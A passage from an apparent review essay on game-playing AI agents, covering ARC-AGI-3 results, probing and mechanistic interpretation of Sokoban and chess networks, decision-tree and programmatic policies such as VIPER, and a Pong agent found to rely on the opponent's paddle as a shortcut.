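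This is what we would expect from Sutton's Bitter Lesson, although the announcement gives no figures for the comparison. The third-placed agent also fits this pattern, since its best run had most of its extra components turned off. The second-placed agent, however, kept a hand-written rule that favours clicks on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons.

Help that works in one game may also do nothing in another. Before the launch, researchers built a setup for three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried it on other games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game.

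OPINE-World's counts, however, were made by hand and helped a great deal. They record which questions are still unanswered, not what a tile does, so they are closer to a way of learning than to a piece of knowledge. The model they helped was weaker than those of late 2026.

### Do these models learn as people do?

The reasoning models that Botos and colleagues tested first won a level about as quickly as people did, but behaved less like people afterwards. People usually took a shorter route the next time, while several of the Qwen models replayed their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one had come up in their written reasoning.

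Botos and colleagues also compared the models with brain activity. They gave each model text versions of the screens people had seen in the scanner and recorded the activity inside its network. They tested how well a weighted sum of this activity predicted the scanner's signal during play they hadn't used to fit it. In visual areas, the correlation was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best models and below 0.015 for the best deep reinforcement learning agent. Networks of the same design with random weights did more than six times worse than trained ones, so the match depends on what the models had learned.

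A correlation of 0.10 is modest and accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal, although brain scans are very noisy and studies of people listening to stories report similar values. The match reflects how the models represented the current state of the game, and isn't evidence that they learn or plan like people. The researchers cleared each model's memory between moments, and shortening the history of play to a tenth of its length made little difference. The comparison with EMPA covered only its rules, converted into lists of numbers, and left out its exploration and planning.

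### Experience produced it, structure carried it

The ARC-AGI-3 results can be read as favoring experience over explicit structure. Nobody gave Astra a list of possible game rules or told it how to find objects. The best official score rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months, mostly because developers trained better models, although the change of setting also helped. In Tycho, the advantage of adding a world model shrank from nine points to about one at most. Rodionov likewise found that a better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than the choice of agent design.

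On the other reading, the fast learner worked as the advocates of structure had said a fast learner would. It tracked objects, wrote down rules, tested them, planned with them, and sometimes turned them into programs. The games also rest on the ideas that Lake and colleagues wanted to build into machines, such as objects, physics and goals.

The two readings are compatible because one is about where the ability came from and the other is about what the agent did with it. Together they describe knowledge that is both learned and explicit, the combination Geffner argued for. The results count against the stronger claim that people have to build objects and causal rules into an agent by hand, but they don't show that an agent can do without such ideas. Astra may have learned them from its training data, and we can't tell from its notes how much of its play depended on them, since it also had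 its hidden state.

It is also unclear how new the games were to these models. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, which would make P larger and the test easier. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something similar may have happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

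### What these games leave out

In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a single observation can establish a rule. Learning would be much slower if outcomes were random. If a lever worked either 50% or 60% of the time, any agent would need roughly 100 pulls to tell which, because the standard error of its estimate would still be 5 percentage points after 100 pulls.

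The games also don't advance until the agent acts, so Astra could reason for as long as its budget allowed before each move. A robot that is losing its balance can't do that. Mistakes do little harm, since restarting a level takes one action, and every game has a fixed goal that a person can usually reach within 20 minutes. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that a perfect score is not proof of general intelligence.

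## What can be found out by inspecting a trained network

One argument for building explicit structure into agents is that it makes them easier to interpret. This argument is weaker if researchers can inspect an opaque network after training and find out what information it contains. It is weaker still if they can also find out how the network computes that information and whether it uses it.

### Why the numbers resist reading

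A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activity, the numbers its units compute, changes with every screen. Neither is labeled, and one unit often helps represent several things.

Suppose a key on the screen raises the activity of two units by 1 each, while an enemy raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The first unit has an activity of 1 whether the screen shows a key or an enemy, so its activity alone doesn't show which is present. Half the sum of the two activities shows whether there is a key, and half their difference shows whether there is an enemy. Someone who knows which combinations to look for can easily extract this information, but a real network has far more than two units.

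Different weights can also produce the same output. If one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, the result is the same as multiplying by 1 and then by 6. Training determines only the overall factor of 6, so the 2 and the 3 mean nothing on their own. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had this problem with a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they multiplied the layers together and interpreted the product instead.

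### Heat maps

Researchers often inspect a game-playing network with a heat map, which shows the parts of the screen that affect its output. One way to make the map is to blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and measure how much its output changes. Repeating this across the screen gives every patch a score, which researchers show as a colour.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested whether a heat map that lights up at the tunnel is good evidence that the agent aims for it. They moved the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to look for tunnels, the bright spot should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it became fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when the tunnel moved right. The original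 map was therefore poor evidence that the agent aimed for tunnels. The agent may still have aimed at some tunnels, since they did not measure where it sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. When Atrey and colleagues changed the number on the screen, the agent usually died sooner, so it did depend on the score. But different changes harmed its play to different degrees while the maps stayed much the same, so the maps didn't show how the agent used the score. Measurements also showed almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how brightly the maps highlighted it, although enemies had seemed to light up more when they were close.

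Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used heat maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

### How to look for a plan

Probing starts with a specific question about the network rather than a picture. The best-studied case is a network that plays Sokoban and uses a 2019 design called DRC. It is model-free, and nobody programmed it to search ahead, yet it solves more levels when it has time to compute before its first move. This suggests that it plans, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

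DRC's memory is laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. The network runs through its layers three times before every action.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in this memory as follows:

1. They chose two concepts that a plan would need. For every square, one is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.
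2. They ran the agent on 3,000 levels, saved its activity and filled in the correct answers afterwards, when they knew what it had done.
3. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from a square's 32 numbers. The probe has one weight per number for each of the five answers, or 160 in total, and chooses the answer with the highest weighted sum. The agent's own weights stayed the same.
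4. They tested the probe on 1,000 new levels and compared it with a probe that saw only the board.
5. They changed the activity to see whether the agent's behaviour followed.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful classifier might solve the puzzle itself and find a plan that the agent doesn't have. The comparison in step 4 also guards against this. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent's own computation had made its future moves easier to predict.

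The last step is necessary because, as with OC-STORM's numbers for each object, finding information doesn't show that the agent uses it. Suppose a square had only two channels, with activities of 1 and 0. If the probe's weights are (1, 2) for "right" and (2, 0) for "down", the scores are 1 and 2, and the probe predicts "down". Adding the weights for "right" to the activity changes it to (2, 2), so the scores become 6 and 4 and the probe predicts "right". If the agent then pushes the box right, the activity that the probe read influences the agent's actions.

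### Changing the agent's mind

Bush and colleagues tried this on levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the agent towards the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases where the routes were for the agent to walk, and in 80.6% where they were for a box to follow. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

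This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes decode. However, the levels were simple, and the 200 of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 hand-made designs.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, also showed plans forming. The plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once. In some examples the agent started planning an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. In a broader test that supports the same account, the agent had to wait five steps before moving, and its plans matched its later actions more closely the longer it waited.

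The study shows how the network represents two concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour. It doesn't identify which weights produce the plan.

### Fifty steps ahead, and a reason to pace

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) trained another DRC network, with 1.29 million parameters, and tested it on harder levels. The paper's box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

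They also compared how well several probes predicted the agent's behaviour with how often changing the network's activity altered the agent's next action as intended. The F1 score in the table is high only if a probe finds most real cases and raises few false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Where a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Where the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% |
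| The next box | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| The next target | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The second and third probes predict fairly well but give people almost no control, so good prediction is weak evidence that the network uses the information. The low figure for the player's moves seems to conflict with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that the player's planned route matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. The hand-made levels tested that situation, while the harder levels mixed it with box-pushing.

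Even the box probe failed half the time. The agent often did not push a box where it would get stuck. The success rate rises to 82.5% if success in one of the three alternative directions is enough, as long as that direction avoids an obvious dead end.

The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty of 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues called this pacing and suspected that it gave the network time to compute. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level. The plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during pacing, compared with 0.60 at similar moments without it. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of early circles. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced many of their circling steps with waiting.

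Someone who only watched the game would probably have thought the pacing was a fault. The probes helped explain it, but much of the evidence came from the waiting experiments, which did not require access to the network's activity.

### The mechanism in the kernels

A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the same network without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers by hand and could read many of them directly. For example, if the channel for "right" is active on a square, a box on that square will go right.

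| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| The path of a box | 20 |
| The path of the player | 10 |
| Several directions of movement combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| The position of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No pattern found | 21 |

The first three groups hold the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

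They then looked at the kernels, small grids of weights that a convolutional network applies around every square. These build a plan in several ways:

- Some kernels start short paths next to boxes and targets.
- Others extend them. If "right" is active on one square, the kernel also activates it on the next square to the right. Similar kernels work backwards from the target.
- Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction to another, which lets a path turn. Because they are weaker, paths go straight on where they can.
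- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The extending kernels carry it back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another route take over.
- Where two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one wins. When the researchers removed the connections between two directions, both routes stayed active.

The extending kernels encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The agent therefore has part of a world model, although its designers call it model-free. That term describes how they built and trained the agent, and doesn't rule out that it learns to predict some effects of its actions.

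The mechanism also showed that the agent's preferences differ slightly from its reward. The reward favours short solutions, but the activity along a path doesn't fall as the path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They also strengthened the extending kernels by a factor of 1.4, which allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 board. Predicting the effects of such changes is better evidence of understanding the network than giving its parts plausible labels.

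This is the most complete of the three accounts, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as partial. More than a fifth of the channels have no label.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is harder to understand because it plays better than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether its network contained human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. They used 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others from the chess program Stockfish. For each concept, they trained a separate probe on every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

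Many concepts were hard to predict from AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 training steps, after which accuracy rose quickly. Accuracy typically increased over the first ten of the 20 layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the pieces on the board. After about 128,000 steps, the formula's piece values were close to those in chess books.

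The researchers didn't change the network's activity, so these results show that the concepts are present, not that AlphaZero uses them. When they broke down the activity without choosing concepts first, they couldn't explain most of what they found in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a chess network with 270 million parameters. Probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deeper ones. The layers closest to the choice of move may therefore be the hardest to describe in human terms.

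### Could grandmasters learn the rest?

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a set of weights v that satisfied this condition at every move:

v · (activity on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity on the rejected line)

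The method selects the set of weights with the smallest total size that satisfies the constraint, which leaves most of the weights at zero. These weights define a candidate concept, a quantity that increases along the moves AlphaZero rates highly.

The researchers tested each candidate concept by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, then checking whether that version chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them just as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

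Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

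The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47% after they saw the solutions. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. They probably learned something, but it isn't clear that they learned the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. No grandmasters studied unrelated solutions for comparison, although the weaker AlphaZero had been tested this way.

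Schut and colleagues also could not say exactly what the concepts were. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square, because the moved pawn would later make a queen sacrifice work. The researchers could explain this position but found it hard to state what it had in common with others that illustrate the same concept. People can apparently learn from an opaque network without getting a description they can check.

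### Larger networks

Researchers have begun to trace computations in Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program trained the same way as AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version with about 109 million parameters, roughly 84 times as many as the Sokoban network.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained stand-ins for the main components of Leela's network. Only a few units in a stand-in are active at once, so each is more likely to have a single meaning. They used the stand-ins and interventions to follow the network's tactical reasoning in a detailed case study. This is a substantial advance on probing for a list of known concepts. However, the stand-ins capture the network's main computation but not all of it, and the case study doesn't cover the rest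 of its play.

Finding a mechanism may also not be enough to predict behaviour. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that in Leela, preferences learned in training can override look-ahead. Someone who correctly identified the look-ahead could therefore still be wrong about the next move.

### What an inspection can miss

A probe tests only for concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance. If a Pong agent steers by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a researcher who probes only for the ball may find that the network represents it and never discover that the agent relies on the paddle. Searching for concepts without a predefined list, as Schut and colleagues did, avoids this problem but can produce concepts that nobody can name.

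Failing to find a mechanism in a network doesn't prove that it is absent either. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the Sokoban network compared the values of different plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in that sense. Their later study found that it did compare plans, in a form their first probe had missed: the path channels hold competing routes, with activity that works partly like a value.

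Each network also takes a lot of effort to inspect. Several studies have produced only a partial account of one small network that plays a single game, and that network was unusually easy to study because its memory has the same layout as the board. Much of the effort may carry over to similar networks, since Taufeeque and colleagues used automatic labelling to help find the same mechanisms in four others. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of Sokoban network and in one that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment. All these methods require access to the network's activity, so outsiders can't use them on a model like Astra, whose reasoning state is hidden.

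These results weaken the claim that only an agent with explicit structure can be understood, but they don't show how to know when the inspection is complete. The 21 unlabelled channels might do nothing important, or they might matter only in situations that the test levels didn't include. In contrast, a reader can check every line of the 20-line Pong program and know that it contains no other rules.

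## How readable trees, rules and programs are, and what they cost in performance

Being able to check every line of an agent's policy is less useful if readable agents have to play worse, so the central question is whether they have to.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. On such data, Rudin says, deep networks often do no better than much simpler models. For example, US courts predict whether someone will be arrested again with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, is equally accurate.

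Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct errors in the data and discover false assumptions, which led to significantly better predictions. Rudin also points out that a graph of the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy, published by the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units and isn't based on data.

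These examples involve single predictions, but an agent makes many decisions in a row, and one mistake can put it in a situation it handles badly. An agent may also have to start from raw pixels rather than meaningful features. A typical decision tree tests one input at a time, so it could need a separate test for each of 7,056 positions to find a one-pixel ball on an 84 × 84 screen, while a convolutional network applies the same detector everywhere.

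Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) develop tree policies in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* but call trees unsuitable for images, because complex shapes require too many leaves. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that designers can make vision networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. The trade-off between readability and performance is therefore easiest to dispute for agents whose inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as positions and speeds.

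### VIPER: copying a network into a tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as "is the ball above the paddle?", until it reaches a leaf, which gives an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a neural network, called the teacher:

1. The teacher plays some games, and VIPER records the states it visits.
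2. VIPER labels each state with the action the teacher would choose.
3. It draws a training set from all its records, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. A standard algorithm fits a tree to this training set.
5. The new tree plays, VIPER records the states it visits, and the process repeats from step 2.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. The tree has to play during training because its mistakes take it to states the teacher never visits, and it needs examples of how to recover. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that small policies trained only on the teacher's states did worse on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

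Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why some mistakes should count more than others. In one version with numbers, the teacher starts in the middle, walks nine cells left and goes down a hatch to a prize of 33. One cell past the hatch, the game ends with nothing. Ten cells to the right of the start is a prize of 32.5. The student can learn only "always left" or "always right":

| Student | Choices that match the teacher's | Prize |
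|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 of 10 | 32.5 |

Plain imitation counts mismatches, so it prefers "always left". A better measure is how much reward the student gives up with each choice:

loss = V(s) − Q(s, student's action)

V(s) is the value of state s if the teacher takes over there, and Q(s, a) is the value if the teacher takes over after action a. "Always left" loses 33 at the hatch. "Always right" loses nothing on its first nine steps, because the teacher could still turn back and win 33, but it loses 0.5 on the last step.

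VIPER uses a simpler measure that gives each state a single weight:

weight = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

The minimum is over all actions. If the ball in Pong is far away and the three actions have values of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, the weight is 0.02. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 0.90, 0.10 and −0.10, the weight is 1, so VIPER is 50 times as likely to pick this state for training. The weights can miss important differences because they depend on the worst action instead of the student's actual mistake. In Bastani and colleagues' version of the corridor, trying to go down anywhere except at the hatch ends the game with no reward. Every cell where the student has a real choice therefore has the same weight, so the weights would not help.

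In Atari Pong, however, VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger, a similar method without weights. The table gives the number of nodes, counting both questions and leaves:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point made VIPER's tree six times larger. These trees take a few numbers as input, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of pixels. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible performance for their size.

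*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of close imitation leading to poor play. In LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, a tree chose the same action as its DQN teacher in 78% of states but earned 46% of the teacher's reward. A logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, matched the teacher in 73% of states but earned 198% of its reward.

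### Learning a tree directly from reward

A designer can train the tree on reward instead of by imitation. But gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, needs small changes in a parameter to have small effects. Slightly moving the threshold in "is the speed above 0.5?" usually changes no decision, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move it.

Some methods train a soft tree, whose splits give probabilities, and convert these to yes-or-no decisions after training, which makes the tree less accurate. Others use yes-or-no decisions during play but calculate updates as if the decisions were soft, so the policy they optimise differs slightly from the one used in play. SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), builds on a method of the second kind. It uses PPO's objective to train a tree instead of a network,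 without a teacher to copy.

Panda and colleagues found a way to write a tree as a neural network that always chooses the same action as the tree, so they could train it without approximation when the actions are discrete. Their trees are oblique, meaning each question compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. These are average rewards over five training runs:

| Task | Leaves | Tree learned from reward | Neural network | VIPER tree of the same depth |
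|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 16 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 16 | −82.5 | −84 | −83.9 |
| LunarLander | 32 | 252.5 | 245 | 86.7 |
| Zerglings (StarCraft II) | 64 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 16 | 282.5 | 276.1 | – |
| BipedalWalker | 128 | 325.4 | 315.3 | – |

The trees matched or beat the networks on every task, which supports Rudin's view. However, Panda and colleagues gave each network only as many parameters as the tree, so a larger network might have done better. VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves to match their LunarLander tree.

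Programs are harder to learn this way. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, represent policies in a small programming language, but they first train a neural network and then search for a program that behaves like it. Their programs drove a simulated racing car more smoothly than networks did and transferred more easily to new environments. Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed such programs even at balancing a pole on a cart. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) found that some of the reported advantage of programs in new environments came from factors researchers had not controlled for.

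### Where the cost appears

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. They used the distillation method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which presented programs that people can explain and edit. These are some of the average rewards:

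| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees did about as well on most of the simpler tasks but lost roughly half the reward on the two hardest robots. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably responsible. An earlier result fits this explanation. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree had 9,757 nodes, or about 4,900 leaves, and scored 4,014 compared with its teacher's 4,189. But that teacher was also much weaker and may have been easier to copy.

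Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their method removes rarely visited branches, replays the task and restores the branches if the score falls too far, since a rarely used branch may still prevent a crash. On continuous LunarLander, the average reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32. The task counts as solved at 200, so the 32-leaf tree just passed. Its standard deviation was 91, and trees of nearby sizes scored below 200, so this result may be partly luck.

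In some practical tasks, a very small policy performs almost as well as a neural network. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reduced a maintenance policy to a decision tree with one question and two leaves. Under this policy, the average lifetime cost of a simulated bridge was 1,594 units, 3.5% above the neural network's 1,541.

Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, to imitate neural networks. For Atari, the policies received lists of objects instead of pixels. Fairly readable policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, though HalfCheetah counted as solved at a score of only 3,000. None solved Seaquest, where the object list contains 180 numbers. Replacing pixels with object lists therefore didn't eliminate the performance loss,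 at least for policies this small.

### Ten leaves and a thousand

A tree with 10 leaves has nine questions, and one with 1,000 leaves has 999. If both are balanced, a person can work out one decision by answering at most four questions in the small tree and ten in the large one, which would take 40 and 100 seconds at ten seconds per question. At that rate, reading the whole tree would take a minute and a half for the small one and nearly three hours for the large one, and the reader would still have to remember how the branches fit together.

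*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) calls a model simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once, and decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation. A large tree with meaningful inputs can be decomposable without being simulatable. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, and even the small tree has slightly more than that.

Kohler and colleagues measured the two kinds of effort separately, using the time a computer takes to choose an action and the size of the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote every policy as a Python program that does one operation at a time. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by time, but small networks could be more readable when measured by size. A small network gave the best balance of readability and reward on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong.

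Counting leaves can also be misleading. Panda and colleagues' LunarLander tree has 31 questions, each with eight weights and a threshold, for a total of 279 numbers. Working out one decision by hand takes five weighted sums, or 40 multiplications, while a balanced ordinary tree with 1,300 leaves needs at most 11 comparisons. Every leaf of the BipedalWalker tree also contains four formulas, one for each motor. If every formula uses all 24 inputs, the tree contains about 16,000 numbers, which makes it hard to call readable.

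A few formulas can still be easy to understand. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Kohler and colleagues print a policy that calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, then chooses the action with the highest score:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

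At p = −0.5, with the car moving right at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. With v = −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases it pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed.

### Studies with human readers

Kohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models that use equations, such as oblique trees. Much of this research concerned classification, such as predicting what a protein does, rather than agents. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticised an earlier tree method because nobody had tested whether people found its policies easier to understand.

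The tests that do involve agents are narrow. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) asked 15 people to work out which actions a tree, a list of rules and a small network would choose in cart-pole. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a tree for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose in four situations. Both studies tested whether people could follow single decisions, not whether they understood the whole policy.

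A short set of rules may also be easy to read because it leaves out some of the agent's behaviour. In *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) studied agents in Wumpus World, where the player searches a cave for gold while avoiding pits and a monster. They reduced each of three DQN agents to 12 or 13 rules, such as "if there is glitter and no stench, grab". The trees behind these rules predicted only about 70% of the agents' decisions.

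A tree for a hand-written logic agent was no more accurate, because its inputs included only what the agent currently perceived, while the agent also remembered where it had been. The logic agent's own rules were readable from the start, and it won 51% of games, compared with 45% for the best DQN. On a larger map, it won 64% and the DQN 15%. Readability did not reduce performance here, but people had to write the rules.

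### Readable rules about unreadable inputs

Qian and colleagues' trees for Ms. Pac-Man earned almost exactly as much reward as their PPO and DQN teachers, but the trees are only partly readable. Their inputs are 16 numbers that a convolutional network computes from the screen's pixels. On one path, the agent takes action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow this rule without knowing what it has to do with ghosts or pellets. The paper also shows trees cut to three levels, while the rewards it reports come from the full trees.

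Object detectors give the inputs meaningful names, but usually add another opaque component. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, note that these detectors need separate training and that experts often have to specify the object types and their relevant properties. If the detector mistakes a ghost for a fruit, a tree with a sensible rule for fruit will send the player into the ghost. Reading the tree would show which rule chose that move, but not why the detector misidentified the ghost.

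### No saving in experience

Copying a network into a tree also doesn't reduce the experience needed to train the network. If the network took 50 million steps to learn, the tree needs those steps plus the extra games it plays while learning to imitate the network. For Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of ten games each.

Training a teacher and then extracting a tree from it can still take less experience than learning a tree directly. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with fitted Q-iteration, an older method that repeatedly refits a tree during learning. Fitted Q-iteration had reached a reward of only 104 after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER reached the maximum of 200 in far fewer, even counting those used to train the teacher.

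SYMPOL and the method of Panda and colleagues replace the network with a tree but keep standard training algorithms such as PPO, so there is little reason to expect a readable policy alone to speed up learning. Code to Control learned faster than PPO, but it also used a language model's prior knowledge.

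## Whether a readable agent is also a correct one

A person can read every line of a short program and still not know whether the lines are right. Explicit structure may help people see an agent's errors, but it doesn't stop the agent from learning them. A common error is relying on a shortcut, a cue that works during training but isn't what the task is about, so the agent does well only until the cue changes.

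### The wrong paddle in Pong

Researchers had tested agents on Pong for over a decade before Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents were playing it by watching the wrong object. Their own agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position, size and colour.
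2. Fixed functions calculate relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses an action from these named quantities. To get the tree, the designers train a small network with PPO and copy it with VIPER.

The Pong tree based its decisions on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

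To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Neural agents that play from pixels failed in the same way, so they had probably learned the same shortcut. Heat maps had not revealed the shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played sensibly.

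The designers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent. In ordinary Pong it averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the old one, so the problem had not shown up in the usual test score either.

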